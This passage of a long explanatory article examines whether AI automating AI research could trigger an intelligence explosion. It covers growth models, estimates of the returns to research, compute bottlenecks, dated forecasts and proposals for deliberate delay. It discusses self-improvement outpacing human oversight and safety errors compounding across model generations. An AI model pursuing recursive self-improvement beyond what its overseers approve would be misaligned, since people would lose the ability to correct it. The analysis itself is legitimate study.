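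OpenAI's models seem closer to the first description. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short of a training technique that people had published, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra wrote no research report that the staff would have accepted. But OpenAI's systems have also proved mathematical results that no intern could, mostly from a single prompt. A system with such uneven abilities can be very useful to a company, but someone has to know which tasks to give it.

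Google DeepMind's clearest evidence of automation is AlphaEvolve's contributions to Gemini's training and Google's chips, but these are individual improvements and don't show how much faster the company now develops models. Chief executive Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. Mowshowitz has urged Google to publish its loss figures too, so that others could at least tell whether its progress has accelerated.

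### Faster with people, or without them

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, while its models improve perhaps twice as fast. These figures are compatible, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project and agents make it eight times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

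$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8.$$

If writing code takes half of a project's time, producing the code instantly would only double the project's speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck when agents began producing more code, so the company added an automated reviewer of proposed changes. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. Staff also have many more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

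A company can therefore double its pace even if every project still needs people. If the inventor of the jar opener used agents to write her software, search for materials and analyze her tests, she might finish in six months instead of a year. But the work would stop if she went on holiday before deciding which cone to keep. Running without people doesn't guarantee faster progress either, as the Infinity Machine's three unattended runs only tied existing records.

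Anthropic's employees describe a similar division of labor. One wrote that people have the ideas and the models "implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. Claude has become better at suggesting the next step in a research session, but the company says Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. Anthropic also argues that progress could keep compounding even if those gaps never close, because each researcher could direct far more work.

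Moving from AL4 to AL5 depends on what a company allows as well as what its models can do. At AL4, a person approves the result. A company might require that approval even for tasks Claude could finish alone, because a mistake in training a new model is expensive or dangerous. Kaplan writes that AI developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If Anthropic follows that principle, its index could remain at zero for fully autonomous work even after its models can do some of it.

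## Whether self-improvement would speed itself up

AI that does research can help make better AI, which can then do better research. This loop speeds up only if each improvement helps research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down. Economists have expressed this condition as a growth model, and current estimates differ on whether it is met.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

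In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the word "unquestionably" because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount. If the second machine were 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, and the gain kept halving, no machine would be more than about 21% better than the first.

### A growth model

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of compute can achieve, and let $R$ be the research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

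$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to more effort. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find. If it is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of $A$ slows the pace by 29%.

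With human researchers, $R$ grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all the research, $R$ rises with $A$, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting $R = kA$ into the formula gives a growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Here are two examples in which the first doubling takes a year:

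| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Up about 7% | Down about 7% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the original | Half the original |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6 months | 22 months |

In both columns, AI improves itself, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the first column, the doublings become so short that the formula predicts infinitely good software after about 15 years. Physical limits would prevent this, so the model can describe only the start of an explosion.

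In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate a much faster acceleration from historical data. They use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling raises the growth rate by 31%. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would probably duplicate some work. If $\lambda$ were 1 and its ratio to $\beta$ stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. Training time is another obstacle, since the third doubling in the calculation takes about 2.6 months and training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could repeatedly improve one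 model after its initial training, or train models more efficiently, but they don't know how much either approach would help.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. Under full automation, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. When progress is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

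Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several published estimates with a new one, in the last row:

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly efficiency of use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

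The second and third rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measured research effort by counting published papers. This misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer relies on a kind of shortcut between layers inspired by work on computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their figures implied an $r$ of about 0.96. That measure misses the ideas OpenAI uses from universities. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, the true $r$ is higher.

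Compute was also growing rapidly during the years these estimates cover. Some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on this growth, in which case $r$ would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Amdahl's law and the remaining human work

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, that part limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes $1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) \approx 5.3$ times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole would be only ten times faster. *My picture of the present in AI* uses similar reasoning to estimate that making engineering 1.6 times faster at AI companies makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is just part of the labor, and progress also depends on experiments, data and larger training runs.

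The limit that Amdahl's law places on the speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people did 10% of the work at first, they would do 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. The maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 25 times and then to about 62 times.

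Automating more tasks also spreads the same chips over more work. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires that AI learns new research tasks fast enough and that the computing power needed to run it falls fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The results depended most on how quickly AI became more efficient. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

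The 60% figure is probably the weaker part of the model, because it is based on the assumption that only length makes a task hard to automate. People may continue to choose goals and judge results even when these tasks take only a few minutes.

### Can better ideas replace experiments?

AIs doing research would still need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If the stock of chips is fixed, this cuts the returns to a third under a standard economic formula in which more labor can partly make up for a lack of compute. The central estimate for training language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

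That result depends heavily on how much weight the formula gives labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labor 55% of the weight instead of a third. With that weight, the same estimate would fall only to 1.04, just enough for self-improvement to keep accelerating. Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic would have bought more compute for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that extra compute separately lowers AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than 50%.

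Compute would be a stricter limit if extra researchers were useless without extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops the acceleration.

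Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries during this period, and companies put a larger share of their spending into compute. This suggests that compute and labor can replace each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But leading models were also growing, so experiments of similar size to those models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

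The 27 observations are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but changes in the ratio over time could.

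Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also let a company train a more capable leading AI model on the same chips, and a test at that model's full scale takes as much compute as before. Forethought's argument therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models.

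Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports evidence that algorithms often can't advance capabilities without more compute, because those that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies kept buying more chips, which gave researchers good reason to look for methods that suited larger machines. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that worked well on small machines. AI may also choose experiments better than people do, as it did in TasteVal, but those experiments were tiny compared with training a leading model.

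Software progress could also speed up a great deal before a compute shortage stopped the acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress only about 30 times faster. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. Better software can therefore achieve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan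 still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A training method can take little compute to use even if finding it took thousands of experiments.

### How strong is the loop now?

In July 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists released a model that could compare today's feedback with the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

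$$r \times \frac{\text{growth in research effort}}{\text{gain in capability}} \times \frac{\text{gain in capability}}{\text{growth in software efficiency}} > 1.$$

They set $r$ to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, a 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

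The economists then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that range, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required AI to make them about nine times as productive.

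The comparison suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but other published estimates can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain exceeds it. On the other hand, the fourfold productivity gain is probably exaggerated, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% per point. All these percentages are averages, so they could hide a stronger effect from the newest models.

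METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the economists, calls the calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In an experiment described in the paper, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labor diminished much more slowly. If this is typical, a million AI researchers would not be equivalent to a million human ones.

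### Why physical invention fits the model less well

The growth model works for AI software because the research produces software that can immediately do more research. A company can copy a better model onto all its chips and use it to work on the next one. A better jar opener, by contrast, doesn't help its inventor design the next one. Better chips do help engineers design their successors, but new factories and production lines take years to build.

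In physical work, much of the research effort $R$ consists of laboratories, materials and waiting time, which don't automatically improve when software does. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast AI model would have made the University of Georgia's circuit-board run only 1.26 times faster. Chan and colleagues note that, even apart from such delays, fields such as agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

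More capable AI can also earn more revenue, which can pay for chips, laboratories and robots that speed up later research. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in a larger version of their model but leave it out of their calibration, partly because it is slower. They think acceleration is more likely to start in work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics. It might then spread to physical invention through better simulators and robot controllers, although people or machines would still have to build the robots and test the inventions.

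## Forecasts and what could delay them

A growth model can describe how self-improvement would speed up, but not when AI will do all the research. Forecasts by several people in the field range from early 2027 to the 2030s, but they are not all for the same event. A company or government could also decide to delay the full automation of research.

### Dated forecasts

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI attached no probability to this target. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built its planned AI "research intern", according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, an intern carries out well-defined work. Because a researcher also has to decide what work to do, the intern is weak evidence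 that the company will meet its 2028 target.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that this happens in 2027. If it doesn't happen in 2027, these figures imply a 43% chance for 2028. Clark argues that AI advances mostly through engineering, much of which agents can already do. He doubted that 2027 would be the year because research also needs some original ideas, and AI had not yet produced any that transformed a field. Claude and OpenAI's models have since helped settle major open problems in mathematics, so this reason for doubt is now weaker. If no such model exists by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that people have to fix.

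Cotra made a more dramatic extrapolation on 6 November 2026, based on METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. She first worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software, the software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (For example, if software normally supplies half of the progress, tripling its pace gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.)
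2. Better software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments don't increase, the pace rises with the square root of labor. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a software speedup of 2 to 3 times, which takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about 10.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. She doesn't give a probability that it will compound. It wouldn't if Anthropic's faster pace came mainly from a one-time benefit, such as a new training method, or if a shortage of chips for experiments held researchers back.

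*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a shortened quote from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the world is "a couple of months away" from AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Patel also expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more cautious. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports his estimate of about a 10% chance that self-improving AI would arrive within two years and a 50% chance that it would arrive within five. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how far away it is.

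*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an older forecast, written as a detailed scenario about a fictional company. By mid-2027, the company's AI agents do most of its AI research and make progress ten times as fast, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AI does most AI research; superintelligence | Mid-2027; end of 2027 (a scenario, no probability) |
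| OpenAI | October 2025 | "True automated AI researcher" | March 2028 (a target, no probability) |
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor alone | 30% for 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Clune | July 2026 | Self-improving AI | 10% by July 2028; 50% by July 2031 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About November 2027, if acceleration compounds |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equals the best AI researchers; the best experts in every field | Early 2027; 2030 or earlier (no probability) |

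If Clark's probability rises evenly during 2028, his estimate for July 2028 would be about 45%, compared with Clune's 10%. Part of this difference may come from definitions. Clark requires a model that can train a successor, while a system that keeps improving itself through many generations would have to do more.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Long-range forecasts about AI have missed by decades. In 1965, Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 2020, Cotra estimated a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2052. If the condition in her latest extrapolation holds, superintelligence would arrive a quarter of a century before 2052.

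Her short-range record is better. She placed third among more than 400 participants in a 2025 AI forecasting survey, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Clark reports that she first expected agents to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and later thought that about 100 hours was not unreasonable. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours, or a work week, falls between the two. This record supports trusting her forecasts of a measured trend over the next few months. It is much less informative about superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of it against the outcome.

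The first deadline in *AI 2027* is about seven months away. Cotra's calculation implies that Anthropic's software is improving two to three times as fast as before. That pace would have to more than triple by mid-2027 to match the scenario.

### A roadmap with five levels

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They hope that self-improving systems could reduce the rising cost of developing AI, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The roadmap sorts systems by which decisions people have handed over, as described in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026):

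| Level | What the AI decides or does | Share of 491 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed | 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next | The remaining 18.7%, at Levels 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Decides how it adapts after release | |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | 5.9% |

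About 29 papers therefore already count as Level 5, but the scale measures control over the process, not how powerful the system is or how fast it improves. At Level 5, people may still set the objective, protect the tests, grant access to equipment and veto a release. A small program that rewrites its own search procedure could qualify without producing a better language model. The researchers regard sustained gains from one generation of models to the next as an unsolved problem.

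### The case for doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people have to reorganize work and institutions around it. This argument is weaker inside an AI company, which can change its own procedures quickly. A version that does apply there is that the tasks agents have taken over may be unusually easy to describe, to separate from other work and to score, as Toner and colleagues explain. If so, rapid progress on those tasks only brings companies sooner to the ones agents can't do. The August study, in which agents handled the engineering but failed to rethink their experiments, fits this view.

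Zitong Yang, who had a model write its own training text for his Stanford dissertation, named two such tasks in his interview with Schlak. The first is setting goals. People still decide which part of the code AI should improve, whereas a truly autonomous system could be told only to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. The second is judging results, which Yang considers the main gap. An AI that can't tell whether its new version is better may stop making progress after the first round.

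Verification is also expensive. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, cites a study in which verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. At those shares, an AI that produced every idea and line of code for free would lower the total cost by at most about a quarter, so making verification cheaper would help far more.

Salvaggio argues that recent progress in code and mathematics doesn't show that models are improving at everything else they would need to build better successors. He attributes much of that progress to companies rewarding models for text that leads to answers a program can verify. Each self-improvement loop depends on some signal that stands in for human judgment, and a model can't produce equally good signals for every part of itself. The agents in a team are also usually copies of one model, so they converge on similar ideas,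 which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

Research on self-improvement does concentrate on checkable problems. In the audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 65 of the 90 studies that called their systems recursive self-improvement worked on such problems. But some systems have improved more of the "self" than Salvaggio's argument suggests. In an experiment described by 虎嗅网, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly and kept improving for eight rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or made themselves worse. MetaRSI, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng count among the few fair tests, compared an original improvement procedure with an updated one, using the same starting system and budget. The updated one added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Both results are modest and concern tasks with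 clear scores, so they are better evidence about the "self" than about judgment.

### Two replies

Clune told Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and need only refinement. He compares self-improving AI to image generation, which produced poor pictures a decade ago and highly realistic ones a few years later. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's failures are permanent, but it leaves out the difficulty Yang considers most important, which is judging research directions. That takes much longer than seeing whether a picture of a dog looks like a dog.

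Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, expects the real leap to come when AI can act in the physical world as well as a person. Robots that could operate every machine and tool could then build more robots, and he imagines a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. This partly answers Yang, because a robot that can run experiments can get an outside check on its ideas, but that ability doesn't give it a reason to choose one experiment over another. Google's July model, which usually failed to install a light bulb, is also far from the physical skill Schmidhuber describes.

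### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop for AI company researchers, forecasters and policy experts in July 2025. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. The workshop report describes four such models, and the last column of this table is an inference about what each would look like in measurements.

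| Model | What happens | What measurements would show |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement helps AI take over more of the remaining work | The pace keeps rising while people's share of the work approaches zero |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more work, but further improvements become too hard to find | Agents do most of the work, yet the pace falls |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay with people and limit the rest | The pace levels off, and the same human tasks remain |
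| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do | The pace may be fast, but people's jobs keep changing |

A doubling of Anthropic's pace fits the early part of all four. Each side can also explain away evidence against it. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting slow progress could blame a lack of general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that data may not settle the matter in advance, and that an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out.

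Some observations would still help forecasters. The workshop report recommends tracking how AI performs on "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or depend on other people. It orders the skills of AI research from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a strategy. The time AI takes to progress from one skill to the next might indicate when it will reach the last. Companies could also disclose how much compute they use for experiments that AI designed, or how long they use a model internally before releasing it. If a company stopped hiring junior engineers but kept hiring research scientists, it would probably expect to automate only the engineering soon.

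The companies hold most of this information. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if AI systems inside these companies began to lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant amounts of money. He said this would substantially change his views. Her test is useful because he accepted it in advance, and because people would grant that authority only to a system they had found reliable.

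### Deliberate delay

People could also choose to slow progress. One reason, which Clark gives, is that small errors in a method for keeping AI safe could compound over generations of AI. If the method kept 99.9% of its accuracy in each new generation, about 95% would remain after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which could happen if new generations arrive faster than people can follow.

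In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Fortune reports that several AI leaders joined such a call in the middle of that month. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, so a limit based on it might not restrain the systems that matter.

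The Rundown AI reports that if AI can fully automate AI research, OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to halt further development until it has defined suitable safeguards. One sign of full automation would be a sustained run of model generations that each take a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic, well short of fivefold, though OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines.

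US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a ban would need to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because engineers already use each generation of models to write code for the next.

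Whether companies would stop voluntarily depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats this as a problem in game theory. In an invented example, two companies can each start self-improvement or wait. If both wait, each gets a benefit of 3. If both start, each gets 1, because the race is dangerous. If only one starts, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by starting, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if they both waited than if they both started. If starting alone is also dangerous and the company that does so gets only 2, a company that trusts its rival to wait will wait too, so an agreement can hold if each side can check on the other. Which game the companies are playing depends on how dangerous they think self-improvement is, and Conitzer argues that nobody yet has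 a clear framework for predicting its outcomes.

### Software, chips, laboratories and factories

The forecasts mostly concern AI research, which is only one kind of invention. This table separates what people have predicted from what the evidence suggests. The dates in the last column are rough inferences that assume no ban or long pause.

| Area | Published forecast | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Clark: about 60% that a frontier model can train its successor alone by the end of 2028 | By 2028, agents often complete well-tested projects unattended, but vaguely stated needs take longer |
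| Chips | Krishna and colleagues: experienced architects working with agents will take complex chips to tape-out in three to six months (no date) | A factory makes a working chip designed almost entirely by AI by about 2028, and people still approve tape-outs |
| Laboratory science | Patel: AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier | By about 2030, unattended runs are common in specially equipped laboratories, though people maintain the machines and choose most questions |
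| Manufactured products | Schmidhuber: robots will build and improve more robots (no date) | Reliable invention without people is unlikely before the 2030s |

Software comes first because tests return results within seconds, but even there AI rarely works unattended. AI writes more than 75% of Google's new production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with very little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网. Chip designers can do much of their testing in simulation, and 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's AI-assisted designs improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to about 14%. But manufacturing adds months to each attempt, and mistakes are expensive.

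For laboratory science, Toner and colleagues identify two uncertainties: how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how often scientists must see one experiment's result before designing the next. Fifty successive rounds of Ginkgo's 20-hour protein reactions would take six weeks even if the AI chose each round instantly. If AI learns from little data and simulators can replace many of these rounds, laboratory work could advance much sooner than the table suggests.

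A manufactured product also has to survive use, and some durability tests can't be reliably sped up. If the inventor of the jar opener started a two-year ageing test today by putting a new rubber cone in a kitchen drawer, she would get the result in December 2028, when Clark's forecast comes due.
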